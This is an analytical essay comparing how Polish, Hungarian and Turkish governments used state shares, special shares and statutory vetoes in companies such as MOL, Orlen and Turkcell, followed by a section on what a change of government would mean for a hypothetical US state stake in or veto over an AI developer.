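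A state can also acquire shares by seizing companies. Courts eventually ordered the confiscation of the Koza-İpek companies, the Treasury became their owner, and a presidential decree of August 2024 moved the shares to the wealth fund. The fund renamed the holding company Türk Altın. The holding company's three listed companies now give the fund a mining business it did not have to buy. The fund's list of holdings does not show that police and prosecutors took part in the acquisition.

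In the autumn of 2025 trustees again took over television channels. They took over Can Holding, which owned Habertürk, Show TV and Bloomberg HT, in a money-laundering investigation, and then Tele1, an opposition channel, after police detained its editor-in-chief on suspicion of espionage. Can Holding's channels were not known for opposing the government, so a political motive is harder to see there than at Tele1. SDIF's *Annual Report 2025* still has separate tables for companies under trusteeship that the fund has put up for sale and for lawsuits about them in Turkey and abroad.

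The sale of a seized channel, during or after trusteeship, may matter most for democracy, because the buyer becomes an ordinary private owner, as Çalık did in 2008, and keeps the channel after the government that arranged the sale has left office. A new president could appoint new heads of the deposit insurance fund, but could not take back a channel the fund had sold without another court case.

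### Istanbul's companies after 2019

Ekrem İmamoğlu of the CHP narrowly won Istanbul's mayoral election on 31 March 2019, ending 25 years of rule by Islamist parties and the AKP. The electoral authority annulled the result, and he won the rerun on 23 June by about 800,000 votes. AKP appointees ran the around 30 companies that the city owned, including the gas distributor, a bread producer, car parks and a media business.

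That year the trade ministry instructed company registries that the municipal council had the power to choose who appoints the directors of municipal companies, which mayors had done until then. In Istanbul the AKP and its nationalist ally still had a council majority, so under the new reading the AKP would have kept control of the city's companies despite losing the election.

The AKP had run Istanbul for most of those 25 years without objecting to the mayor's power to fill these seats, and the ministry objected when another party won. Its view still had some merit. The council is also elected and represents more than one party, and letting a mayor alone fill dozens of well-paid seats invites patronage. The same rule would also have restricted AKP mayors in cities where the opposition controlled the council.

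İmamoğlu resisted the ministry's instruction, which delayed his appointees' takeover of the companies but did not prevent it. Law and Justice similarly changed the rules of Poland's regional environment funds, but it did so through an act of parliament, which is harder to contest than a ministry's interpretation. In 2024 the CHP also won a majority in the council, after which the rule could no longer help the AKP.

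In March 2025 police detained İmamoğlu, by then the favourite to run against Erdoğan, along with many municipal officials and managers of city companies. Prosecutors accused them of corruption in the companies' contracts, while the CHP called the detentions an attempt to remove a rival. The allegations deserve a proper trial, since a mayor can use city companies to help his party just as a president can use state companies. Controlling the companies had not protected İmamoğlu from detention, but the council's new CHP majority chose an acting mayor from the party, so the opposition kept control of them.

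## Special shares and statutory vetoes in the three countries

In the cases so far, ministers, presidents and mayors used shares mainly to choose who ran a company. The holder of a pure veto can only block certain decisions, so a veto looks like a safer power to give a government that one may later distrust. The Hungarian state has a single special share in the oil company MOL, the Turkish state has special shares in Türk Telekom and Turkish Airlines, and Polish ministers can object to some company decisions under acts of 2010 and 2015. The MOL share comes closest to a pure veto, but most of the decisions it can block concern who runs the company.

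### What MOL's "B" share can block

After Orbán's government gave away its ordinary MOL shares, the state still had eight votes. In an interview reported in Infostart's *Tőzsdei szakértő* (2026), the stock market analyst Tamás G. Korányi said they came from eight ordinary shares left over from a former golden share. But MOL's *Alapszabálya* (2024), its articles of association as of April 2024, lists one "B" share with a nominal value of 1,000 forints. An ordinary share has a nominal value of 125 forints and one vote, so the "B" share has eight.

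In MOL's *Articles of Association* (2012), the ordinary shares had a nominal value of 1,000 forints and the "B" share, the state's golden share, had one vote. MOL has since split each ordinary share into eight but left the "B" share whole. The state's eight votes therefore came from that one share, which had kept all its powers.

Eight votes out of about 819 million make no difference to a result. The share matters because some proposals fail unless its holder votes for them:

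| Proposal | If MOL's board supports it | If the board opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the voting cap, the "B" share's rights or the list of decisions that need a three-quarters majority | State must vote yes | State must vote yes |
| Elect or dismiss directors, supervisory board members or the auditor | Ordinary rules | State must vote yes |
| Decide what to do with the profit | Ordinary rules | State must vote yes |
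| Change the rules on directors' terms, the board's powers or capital increases | Ordinary rules | State must vote yes |
| Give up control of MOL's refineries | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules |

Since the articles require a yes vote, the state can block a proposal by abstaining or not attending.

Most of the veto works only when the board and the government agree. The government can stop shareholders from electing a candidate they proposed against the board's wishes, but not one the board proposed.

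Suppose a foreign oil company bought 60% of MOL. MOL's articles would still limit it to 10% of the votes, as they do every shareholder, including the state. The buyer would need three quarters of the votes cast and the state's consent to remove that cap. It would also need the state's consent to replace directors against the board's wishes. A hostile takeover would therefore be almost impossible while the government and the board both opposed it, which is reasonable protection for Hungary's largest oil company.

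The same clause protects directors from long-standing shareholders. If Hungarian pension funds thought MOL's managers were doing badly and proposed new directors, the board could oppose the candidates and the government could then block them by not attending the shareholder meeting. Directors therefore have a good reason to get on with whichever party is in power.

The dates in MOL's governance report (MOL 2026) fit this. Zsolt Hernádi, the chairman and chief executive, has sat on the board since February 1999, under governments of both main camps. Three other directors joined on 29 April 2010, days after Fidesz won that year's election. But long service could also mean that shareholders were satisfied, and the state had other ways to influence MOL when it owned over a fifth of the company.

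MOL's special share doesn't give the state a veto over the sale of its refineries or gas transport business, although protecting strategic assets is the usual argument for having such a share. Under the articles, only the general meeting can approve handing over control of the refineries at Százhalombatta and Tiszaújváros, or reducing MOL's stake in its gas transport subsidiary to below 25% plus one vote, but neither decision needs the state's consent. Other laws may protect these assets.

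### The share before and after the 2026 election

The clauses that create the veto do not require the state to give reasons, publicly or privately, and do not specify a deadline or the grounds for refusal. The share belongs to the state, so Tisza's ministers gained control of it when they took office, without any vote or transfer.

MOL's articles refer to the special share's "holder", and their clause on transfers does not reserve the share for the state. Unless another law prevented it, Orbán's government could have given the share to a foundation together with the ordinary ones. The foundation's trustees and MOL's board could then have blocked the new government's candidates until parliament changed the constitution in June. Orbán's government kept the share, perhaps because nobody thought of transferring it or because the government expected to win the election.

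The government used other means to keep its people at MOL. In early March 2026 the company moved its annual meeting from 23 April to 10 April, two days before the election. It gave no official reason, and this time it did not invite journalists or broadcast the meeting. Népszava's *Két nappal a választás előtt a Mol 25 milliárdot ad az MCC-nek* reports that people close to MOL suspected the aim was to ensure that executives linked to the government had their terms renewed.

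The meeting extended the terms of five board members until 2031, a year after the next general election is due. Two of them, the directors Oszkár Világi and György Bacsa, were also trustees of the MOL–New Europe Foundation. The other three sat on the supervisory board: Péter Kaderják, a founder of Fidesz and former state secretary; Lajos Dorkota, a former Fidesz member of parliament; and Ivan Mikloš, a former Slovak deputy prime minister.

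The board almost certainly supported its own members, so the special share would have played no part. The new government inherited a veto over future proposals, but it could not use the share to reverse appointments that shareholders had made a few weeks before it took office.

Magyar obtained the delay to MOL's dividend without the special share. He met Hernádi six days after the meeting, before he became prime minister, and MOL's top executives recommended the delay the next morning, according to 24.hu's *Fordulatra kényszerült a Mol Magyar Péter felszólítása után* (2026).

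When Magyar demanded that MOL not pay MCC its dividend, Orbán's government still held the special share. The share would not have helped Magyar anyway, because the board had proposed the dividend and the shareholders had approved it. He succeeded because he had just won an election. After his demand, MOL's shares quickly fell from 4,344 forints to less than 4,170, which cut the company's market value, at least for a while, by about 140 billion forints, more than five times what MCC was due. A veto with published grounds and a deadline would probably have alarmed investors less than an open-ended demand from an incoming prime minister.

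None of these reports mentions a proposal that failed because the state withheld its "B" vote. This is weak evidence that the share had no political effect, since a veto also deters people from making proposals they expect it to block. The clearer political uses of MOL were the dividends for MCC and the renewed terms, and neither depended on the share.

### What a new government still cannot do

Korányi expects changes in MOL's management by spring 2027 at the latest. He thinks the state can almost win shareholder votes alone. He puts its share of the votes at about 27.5%, including the Corvinus foundation's shares, and holders of only 55–60% of the shares usually attend. On those figures, the state would have 46–50% of the votes at a meeting.

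His estimate ignores the 10% cap. MOL's governance report of April 2026 still refers to the cap's rules on shareholder groups, so the cap was probably still in force. MOL's articles treat two shareholders as one group if one can influence how the other votes. The state now exercises the founder's rights over the Corvinus foundation, so the two may well count as a group. In that case they could together cast only 10% of all votes, or roughly a quarter of those cast at a typical meeting.

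The cap also makes the earlier gifts to foundations look more useful. As a single owner, the state could not vote more than 10% of MOL. Three foundations with about 10% each could together vote about 30%, provided that MOL did not treat them as one group. When two of the foundations closed, 15.24% of the company went to a single owner, which cannot vote about a third of those shares. Avoiding the cap would have been a good reason for Fidesz to divide the shares, though it may not have been the actual reason.

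Other rules slow down any attempt to replace the board:

- Dismissing a director takes three quarters of the votes cast. At ORLEN, an absolute majority can remove an elected supervisory board member.
- A meeting can dismiss only one director, and shareholders must then wait three months before dismissing another. Removing six of the ten would take at least 15 months.
- Electing directors does not need a three-quarters majority, so it is easier to wait until a director's term ends. Terms last up to five years.

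A determined majority could start by removing Hernádi from the board, which would also end his chairmanship. But the remaining directors would choose the next chairman and chief executive.

The directors could rely on the "B" share to stop shareholders' proposals while they and the government were on the same side. They no longer can, because voters changed the government and the new one would vote yes to its own candidates. This helps the new government, but the share does not give it the votes to elect anyone.

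### The EU Court's rule on golden shares

The EU Court of Justice treats a state's special rights in a company as restrictions on the free movement of capital, because they can discourage investors from buying the company's shares. A state may keep such a right only if it serves a legitimate public interest, goes no further than that interest requires, and rests on objective criteria that investors can know in advance and challenge in court.

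In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the Court accepted Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies. The shares let a minister oppose decisions about pipelines and other strategic assets if they threatened the country's energy policy. The minister had to act within strict time limits and give formal reasons, which a court could review. *State Owners in the Internal Market* (Bartha and Horváth, 2026) explains that the Court accepted the arrangement because security of energy supply in a crisis was a legitimate aim.

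MOL's special share would do badly on the same test. It covers directors and dividends but not the refineries, and it does not require the state to give reasons or meet a deadline. Even so, no EU proceedings have found it illegal, and Bartha and Horváth think it would be hard to challenge.

Their argument relies on a 2013 judgment about Volkswagen. A German law required a four-fifths majority for important decisions at the carmaker, so the state of Lower Saxony could block them with its 20% of the shares. The European Commission wanted Germany to change both the law and Volkswagen's articles of association. The Court rejected this and held that a private company's articles were not a state measure. EU rules on capital movements apply to state measures, and MOL's special share exists only in MOL's articles.

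If Bartha and Horváth are right, a government must justify a veto it puts into a statute but not the same veto in a company's articles, so the less accountable form is the safer one for a government to hold. One could object that the state is hardly an ordinary shareholder in MOL, which was created in 1991 when a government resolution turned a state trust into a company. A court might ask whether the state had written the privilege for itself.

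EU law is also stricter about a golden share than about full ownership. The treaties leave each country free to decide whether companies are public or private, and the Court has accepted nationalisation since the 1960s. A state may therefore own a whole company, but if it sells the company and keeps a veto, it has to justify the veto. This makes sense in a common market, where investors need to know what they are buying. The rule does little to protect democracy, because an owner who can appoint the management has far more to offer a political party than the holder of a veto.

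### Polish ministers and Turkish special shares

Poland put its vetoes into acts of parliament. The act of 2010 lets a minister object to certain resolutions of energy companies, and the act of July 2015 requires consent for large stakes in protected companies. Neither power depends on owning shares, so a government keeps both if it sells its stake. Unlike MOL's share, both are clearly state measures, so an objection has to meet the EU Court's conditions.

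Both powers belong to whoever holds the ministerial post. Civic Platform was in government when parliament passed the two acts, but Law and Justice took over both powers within four months of the second and kept them until Tusk returned to office. The members of parliament who voted for the 2015 act with a Russian buyer in mind also determined what their main opponents could later do to investors.

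These powers add little in companies such as ORLEN, where a minister can already replace the supervisory board. They matter more in private companies, and the 2015 act seems easier to misuse. A minister could refuse a foreign buyer on security grounds and leave a state-controlled company as the only bidder. If that company then made the purchase, the government would have used its veto to gain appointment rights in the business.

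It would be hard to tell from one such case whether the motive was security, the increase in domestic ownership that Law and Justice openly sought, or the jobs that another state company would provide. It would be better to compare the refusals by each party's ministers, the reasons they gave and who eventually bought the companies.

The Turkish state holds special shares in Türk Telekom and Turkish Airlines, and its wealth fund now holds much larger stakes in both. The president chairs the fund and can usually use that position to block a decision at either company, so the special shares would matter mainly if the fund sold its stakes. The EU Court's conditions do not bind Turkey, which is not an EU member.

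Türk Telekom also shows how little a veto can do when a company's owner cannot pay its debts. The state had its golden share throughout the Hariri company's default, but the problem ended only when the wealth fund bought the creditors' stake, which gave the government control of the board in addition to its veto.

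## What the cases share and how much ownership contributed

The governments in these cases gained little from their vetoes and a great deal from choosing who ran companies. But Law and Justice, Fidesz and the AKP also controlled parliaments, regulators and, in time, many courts, so it is harder to say how much of the damage to democracy came from owning companies.

| Instrument | Holder | Share of votes or capital | Main political use | Check | After an election |
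|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlen shares | Polish minister | 27.5% in 2020, 49.9% in 2025 | Bought regional papers, which refused opposition advertisements | Court suspended approval after the deal had closed | New managers; Orlen still owns the papers |
| TVP | Polish state | 100% | Pro-government news | Governing party ignored a Constitutional Tribunal ruling | New minister took over by liquidation |
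| State money in MBH | Mészáros's companies | 45.75%; the state has 15.01% | Built an ally's bank | Nobody stopped a sale of state shares at under half price | Private owners kept their shares |
| MOL shares in foundations | Trustees | 30.49% across three foundations | Dividends for MCC and other causes | EU funding ban did not end the model | Two foundations closed after a constitutional amendment |
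| MOL's special share | Hungarian state | Eight votes | None known | Mostly works only if MOL's board agrees | Passed to the new government at once |
| Turkcell shares | Wealth fund, chaired by the president | 26.2%, with five of nine board seats | Seats for people close to the government | Constitutional Court annulled an exemption three years late | No change of government |
| Turkish state banks | Wealth fund | 73–100% | Loans for allies to buy media groups | Nobody stopped the loans | No change of government |
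| Istanbul's companies | Mayor | City-owned | Posts for party appointees | Mayor resisted a rule that would have moved his powers | Opposition took over after a delay |

The size of the stake explains little, since about a quarter of the shares was enough for control at Orlen and Turkcell. What happened after an election depended more on where the outgoing government had placed the shares. A ministry's shares passed to the next minister, private owners kept theirs, and Tisza needed a two-thirds majority to gain control of the foundations.

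### What ownership made easier

The best evidence that ownership mattered comes from two attempts by Law and Justice to change who controlled Polish media. President Duda vetoed the party's bill to force Discovery out of TVN. The party succeeded with Polska Press by using Orlen, a state-controlled company, whose purchase needed the competition authority's approval but no vote in parliament or presidential signature. The comparison is imperfect, because Polska Press's German owner wanted to sell and Discovery did not.

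State ownership also let the government act faster. In 2015 the treasury ministry replaced supervisors at three energy companies within three weeks of the government taking office. At the regional environment funds, where the regions appointed most supervisors, the party needed two acts of parliament and did not install its own managers until autumn 2017. The party may have cared less about the funds, but it could not have moved as fast there anyway because it needed legislation.

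State companies also have money that does not pass through the budget, and in Poland their donations paid for the campaign in favour of the judicial reform. Piątek also describes how KGHM bought medical equipment in 2020, including face masks that did not meet European standards, and gave Duda and Prime Minister Morawiecki material for a publicity campaign.

The party had a majority in the Sejm and could have paid for much of this from the budget, as it did when it gave public media 2 billion zloty. But the Sejm debates and votes on budget money in public, and a company's donation or purchase gives the opposition much less to attack. Ownership therefore mainly spared the government scrutiny.

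Much of this was probably legal. Piątek notes that Poland's scores on corruption indicators worsened only slightly in these years, and explains that the law may not treat patronage and cronyism as crimes. If so, even independent prosecutors would have had little to investigate when a minister put a party colleague on a board. Turkish law even exempted the wealth fund from the state auditor.

Kozarzewski explains why politicians hold on to these powers. Politicians can create rents, which are gains extracted through political influence instead of earned in a market, and the people who benefit support them in return. He draws on Sękowski, who distinguishes rents created by regulating private companies from rents created by controlling state ones and thinks the second kind has become more important in Poland. For years the same ministry sold state companies and appointed their boards, so every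 sale reduced the number of seats its minister could fill.

A government that owns companies also regulates them. In Poland Insight (2026), an analyst at the think tank FOR warns that regulators may favour state companies, many of which operate in sectors with little competition. FOR also cites an index in which state-controlled companies make up almost half of Poland's 100 largest by turnover and assets. Their size alone does not prove favouritism, but a regulator who wanted to please a minister would have many chances to do so.

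Makowski makes the strongest claim for ownership's role, calling state companies in Hungary and Poland "key instruments of power consolidation", but his findings are preliminary. Szanyi's edited volume on nine countries, including Hungary, Poland and Turkey, is more mixed. It describes state companies as tools for manipulating prices and markets for political purposes, but also as useful for large public works.

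None of this separates cause from effect. Piątek uses a model by the economist Judit Ricz, in which state intervention and illiberal politics strengthen each other. He finds almost all of the eleven features on her list in Poland, from centralised decisions to attacks on the press. Such a checklist can show that state intervention and illiberal politics occurred together, but not that Poland would have stayed more democratic with fewer state companies.

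### What governments did without shares

Krim (2026), in *Democratic Erosion in Central Europe*, treats control of the economy as one of four methods, alongside control of the media, the use of supposed threats to justify repression, and the weakening of courts and other checks. He finds that governments usually attack constitutional courts first, because these can annul later laws, then the prosecutors and police who could investigate them, and finally ombudsmen and other watchdogs.

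Hungary fits this order. Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, barred it from reviewing budget laws and filled the new seats with loyalists. It then lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of them. Hungary's score on a 0-to-1 index of how far courts constrain the government fell from 0.89 in 2010 to 0.47 in 2025. Most of the deals that built up MBH and 4iG came later, when fewer institutions could have stopped them.

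Poland fits less neatly. In December 2015 the new Sejm elected its own nominees to three Constitutional Tribunal seats that the previous parliament had already filled. In the same month the treasury ministry was replacing company supervisors, which it could do with the shareholder votes it already held, without needing a friendly court.

Private owners contributed much to the backsliding in Hungary, including by building up the nearly 500 media titles that ended up in KESMA. Krim argues that allied firms owed their position to captured oversight bodies, including the competition authority, the procurement authority and the State Audit Office, which enforced the rules selectively. Krim's argument is a good reason not to focus on shares alone, but it understates the role of state ownership. Fidesz's allies benefited from the state's ownership of Eximbank and MFB, though they did not need the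 state to own their companies.

Slovakia is a better counterexample. The state controls companies in few sectors, but in 2024 Robert Fico's government abolished the special prosecutor's office that was investigating people close to his party, and passed a law that replaced the public broadcaster with a new institution. Slovakia had fallen to 0.62 on the same index of judicial constraints, while the Czech Republic stood at 0.87. The Czech state controls companies in about as few sectors, so differences in ownership can't explain the gap.

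Law and Justice also had ways of winning votes that would have remained even if every state company had been privatised. Gromadzki and colleagues, cited by Piątek, found that the party's child benefit, Rodzina 500+, raised its share of the vote in 2019. Piątek and two colleagues studied a government fund for local investment and found that, when officials could choose the recipients, mayors aligned with the government were more likely to get money and received more per resident.

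### Patronage is older and more common than backsliding

Governments that fill state company boards with supporters often do not go on to weaken democracy, which suggests that ownership was not the main cause of backsliding in these three countries. Szarzec and colleagues found election-related board changes in Polish data going back to 2001, long before the attacks on the courts. Makowski reports intense political interference in Spanish state companies after changes of government, but Spain's governments did not capture the courts as Fidesz did in Hungary.

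Romania is harder to dismiss. Volintiru, Toma and Damian (2018) counted 877 board seats that the state filled, with pay ranging from about €1,000 to €30,000 a month. Managers of state companies lasted less than a year on average and almost always left after political changes. Anti-corruption prosecutors had found that money and other resources from state companies reached most of the recent election campaigns. The 2009 presidential campaign, for example, involved illegal funding in exchange for influence over appointments at gas companies.

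Volintiru and colleagues think this badly damages democracy, and they are surely right that it distorts elections. But Romania's governing party was too unstable to take over the state. It had replaced its own government three times in just over a year, and prosecutors were still bringing cases.

The ruling party's aims may therefore be what changed in Poland after 2015. An article in a University of Warsaw sociology journal, *Zawłaszczanie państwa przez partię rządzącą jako konsekwencja demontażu demokracji liberalnej w Polsce*, argues that state capture by the Law and Justice camp differed in nature from earlier patronage because the party was carrying out a plan to replace political and intellectual elites. Innes, in *The Political Economy of State Capture in Central Europe*, looks further back, to competition between parties, and argues that attempts to establish a political monopoly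 in Hungary and Poland followed the collapse of the social democratic left.

The size of the state sector supports this reading. Kozarzewski estimates that state companies account for 9–10% of Poland's non-financial business sector, or 15–16% including indirect control, and that these figures have barely changed for almost a decade. The state's share grew noticeably only in banking. Law and Justice did not need to nationalise much, because earlier governments had left it enough companies to use.

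However, Kozarzewski also provides the best answer to those who point to Hungary's private owners. Polish governments generally sold companies at full price and often to foreigners, so Poland never acquired businessmen powerful enough to capture economic policy. Law and Justice had no ally like Mészáros who could buy 20 regional dailies. If this is right, a party without allied tycoons could use state companies instead, and vice versa. Selling every state company to such tycoons would not have made Poland safer, because it would have become more like Hungary.

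### Comparing more countries

Kozarzewski compares state control across countries but does not test whether it harms democracy. He says that no internationally comparable figures exist for state companies' share of GDP, so he uses two substitute measures. The table gives some of his figures alongside the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness, which includes the competence and independence of the civil service.

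| Country | State control of companies, OECD, 2023 (0–6, higher means more) | State ownership, V-Dem, 2024 (0–4, lower means more) | Government effectiveness, 2023 (−2.5 to 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 4.75 | 2.83 | 0.42 |
| France | 4.22 | 3.20 | 1.14 |
| Finland | 3.72 | 3.14 | 1.74 |
| Norway | 3.00 | 2.75 | 1.80 |
| Hungary | 2.78 | 2.14 | 0.37 |
| Czech Republic | 1.21 | 3.25 | 1.11 |
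| Slovakia | 1.04 | 3.13 | 0.23 |

The OECD's measure counts the sectors, out of 24, in which the government controls at least one company, whatever the company's size. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, asks experts how much of the country's valuable capital the state owns or directly controls. The two measures differ most on Hungary. It is only slightly above the EU average of 2.25 on the OECD's measure, but on V-Dem's it has the most state ownership of any EU country in Kozarzewski's table. The experts may have counted property held by foundations and allies, which would be reasonable but would mean that V-Dem's measure partly reflects political capture.

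Even so, the table shows that the size of the state sector does not by itself determine whether a country backslides. Norway, Finland and France have large state sectors and effective governments, while Slovakia has a small one and a government that has weakened its prosecutors. Large increases in state ownership don't reliably lead to backsliding either. Szanyi notes that the United States and European countries took over large parts of their financial sectors after the 2008 crisis, and most did not follow Hungary.

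Kozarzewski concludes that arrangements that work in France or Norway may fail in Poland, where the public has less control over decision-makers. This is plausible, but the table can't confirm it because it has no measure of democracy and leaves out Turkey, and because effective government may result from restrained parties as well as protect against unrestrained ones.

### Norway's boards

Norway is a useful contrast because the V-Dem experts think its state owns slightly more of the economy than Poland's does. According to the OECD's *Safeguarding State‑Owned Enterprises from Undue Influence*, which uses governments' own answers to a 2021 questionnaire, most members of a Norwegian state company's board must be independent. Members of parliament, ministers and civil servants may not sit on these boards. Only four of the 23 countries compared exclude all three groups.

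Turkey requires no independent board members and lets both ministers and civil servants serve. Norway's rule would have kept Erdoğan from chairing the wealth fund, but not Małgorzata Sadurska from joining PZU's board, because she could take the post as soon as she left the president's office. To prevent such moves, some countries require former politicians to wait before joining a board.

Written rules on whether politicians can sit on state companies' boards don't always match practice. Sweden has no formal ban, but its governments do not appoint politicians. Hungary told the OECD that serving politicians could not sit on these boards, yet in July 2026 Magyar's government was deciding how much to pay the ministers and state secretaries who did. The law may have changed since 2021, or the questionnaire answer may have described something narrower. Viet Nam claims to ban state representatives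 from boards but doesn't count officials of its ownership agency as civil servants.

Norway may also have these rules because its parties were already willing to leave companies alone. If so, a Polish government that copied the rules would get only part of the benefit.

### What the OECD recommends

The OECD wants boards to act as a buffer between the government and the managers. It advises governments to limit or ban state representatives on boards, appoint enough independent members, and choose all members by criteria fixed in advance, with background checks and open procedures. About 45% of the governments it surveyed had no minimum qualifications for board members.

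Its evidence for these recommendations is modest. In a survey of 367 leaders of state companies, those whose boards had more independent members expected less undue influence over decisions and appointments. But the survey measured perceptions, and companies that governments leave alone may find it easier to attract independent board members.

Israel restricts ministers' choice of board members more than most countries do. Candidates compete for places in a pool of about 500, ministers choose from the pool, and a public committee chaired by a retired judge must approve each choice. A minister can still prefer a political ally, but the ally has to be qualified and someone outside the ministry can refuse. This would probably have stopped some of the weaker Polish appointments. The procedure works only while the government does not control the committee, and a parliamentary majority could abolish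 it.

Kozarzewski finds that Poland departs from the OECD's guidelines because ministries both regulate and control companies, appointments are often political, and governments do not say openly when they want a company to serve a political or social goal instead of making money. Correcting these faults would be worthwhile even in a healthy democracy, but Makowski doubts that it would be enough in a country with systemic corruption. He suggests that reforms confined to better management miss the wider political arrangements that let a party capture companies. Turkey's wealth fund is evidence for his view, since the president still chairs it even though it publishes audited accounts and hired an experienced manager from abroad.

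### When shares become a political instrument

State ownership was neither necessary for backsliding, as Slovakia shows, nor enough to cause it, as Norway shows. It contributed most in Poland, where Law and Justice lacked both a constitutional majority and rich allies. In Hungary it mattered mainly through state banks and the shares that Fidesz gave to foundations. In Turkey it mattered mainly through state banks' loans to media buyers, but tax inspectors and prosecutors put more direct pressure on the press.

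A shareholding became dangerous in these countries when one party could choose the people in charge without anyone else's agreement. Parties did this through votes at Orlen, through special rights at Turkcell, and by appointing the first trustees of the Hungarian foundations. A large stake was much less useful to a party without that power, as in the private funds that the Hungarian state mostly financed but could not control.

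The effect of state ownership on democracy also depended on what the company could do for a party. A rail freight company mostly offers jobs, unlike an oil group or a bank, so the patronage at PKP Cargo harmed its shareholders more than it harmed democracy.

Scrutiny failed most often because it came too late. The courts ruled on Polska Press and on the Turkish fund's exemption only after the buyers had taken control, and neither ruling undid the purchase. A check before a deal closes is more useful than a stricter one afterwards.

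The ruling party's intentions are the hardest condition to guard against. Civic Platform's ministers had much the same rights over state companies before 2015 as Law and Justice's had afterwards, but used them mainly to hand out jobs. The people who wrote those companies' articles of association could not have known which party would use those rights next.

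## What a change of government would mean for a state veto over an AI developer

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law giving the American government shares in a frontier AI developer or a formal veto over one. But Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI had each proposed a public stake in the industry, and President Donald Trump was interested. In January 2029 any such power would pass to the next president, who may belong to another party.

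### What American politicians and companies have proposed

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from advanced AI models, AI chips, data centres or robots. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owned half the company. A company with 100 shares would create another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes.

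A new seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each board as its votes allowed. Half the shares are a majority whenever some other shareholders miss a meeting. The directors would promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year (AP, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026).

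The bill had almost no chance of passing when Sanders introduced it, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (Chalfant, 2026) quotes the Democratic senator John Fetterman saying the idea sounded "communist". Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in January and Trump could veto it.

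OpenAI's proposal is much smaller. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised a government stake with officials in 2025, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman and his colleagues want each leading American AI company to give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue for residents. OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The deal might need an act of Congress, and in late November Mint's *Maybe I should do it* still described it only as a reported proposal. A 5% holder can't outvote the other shareholders combined, so the government's influence would depend on any special rights that came with the shares.

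The administration has bought shares in many other companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion. The largest, a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, cost $8.9 billion and was recently worth about $41 billion. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the administration made these investments without congressional approval. It also holds a golden share in U.S. Steel and used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, for some of its deals, according to American Action Forum's *AI*.

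### Influence without shares

The government owns no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, but Ziady reports that its scrutiny delayed new models from both in 2026. The White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners, and export controls applied to Anthropic's most advanced models until the company negotiated their removal.

In November the board of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, accepted the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after he admitted an affair that raised national security concerns. Six days later the board reinstated him after what it called "input from senior levels of the United States government", according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying "The board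 decided to do what we wanted them to do" and reports that the shares rose more than 31% that day.

The directors may have expected that rise, which would have given them a commercial reason to change their minds. But they had refused Huang's offer to return only days earlier, and the president's lobbying came in between. A state can influence who runs a company without a shareholding, but a shareholding gives it the power to insist when the board refuses.

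### If a cabinet secretary votes the shares

In each of the three hypothetical handovers below, Congress gives the government power over an imaginary AI developer, and the opposition then wins the presidency. The timings come from Poland and Hungary.

Suppose first that the state owns 30% of the developer, a cabinet secretary votes its shares, and the articles of association let the state call a shareholder meeting at short notice, as ORLEN's do.

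On the first day the new secretary would control the votes but would not yet have replaced anyone. The company might still start to adjust, as MOL's executives did when they gave way over the dividend before Péter Magyar took office.

The secretary could probably replace enough directors within three months to change the chief executive. Law and Justice's ministers did this at Energa in less than a month, and at almost all the largest state companies within five months. An American secretary might need longer, because many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where removing a director early normally requires a majority of all the shares, not just those present. The secretary could instead wait for the annual meeting, where 30% might be enough, depending on turnout.

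Over a full term, the new chief executive could decide who runs the safety team, which government agencies see a model first, and how a widely used assistant answers questions about the president. In Poland, Law and Justice had governed for five years when Orlen bought the regional newspapers, but within the party's first two years in power PZU was already helping to pay for a campaign about the courts.

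This kind of influence might also be harder to detect than it was at TVP. Polish fact-checkers could compare the broadcaster's evening bulletin with those of private channels because every viewer saw the same programme. An assistant answers each user separately, so to notice a change, researchers would have to ask it the same questions month after month, starting before the election.

If the president's party then lost, its successor would inherit the same 30% and could do all of this again.

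### If a cabinet secretary holds a veto

Now suppose the state owns no shares, but the developer needs a secretary's consent to sell itself to a foreign buyer, move abroad or release a model above a set capability level.

On taking office, the new secretary could not dismiss anyone or give the company orders. The veto would matter only when the company next proposed an action on its list. A foreign bid, for example, might never come. When Tisza's ministers inherited MOL's special share, there was no known occasion to use it.

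Model releases are much more frequent. A developer that released four models a year would need the same official's consent to sell its main product about once in the first three months of a four-year term and 16 times over the whole term. It would have reason to choose a chief executive whom that official liked, or to make its assistant more polite about the governing party, even if nobody asked. MOL's special share gave its directors a similar reason to stay on good terms with ministers.

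Over a full term, the secretary could approve one developer's models quickly and delay a rival's, giving a plausible safety reason each time. A published record of how long each company waited would be better evidence of the motive than a single refusal.

The same veto could also improve on present practice. In 2026 the White House influenced releases through requests and negotiations, with no public list of grounds for refusal. A statute could set grounds, deadlines and a right of appeal, but a government could still make informal requests. The law would help most if it forbade officials to delay a release by any means other than the veto.

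### If an independent body holds the veto

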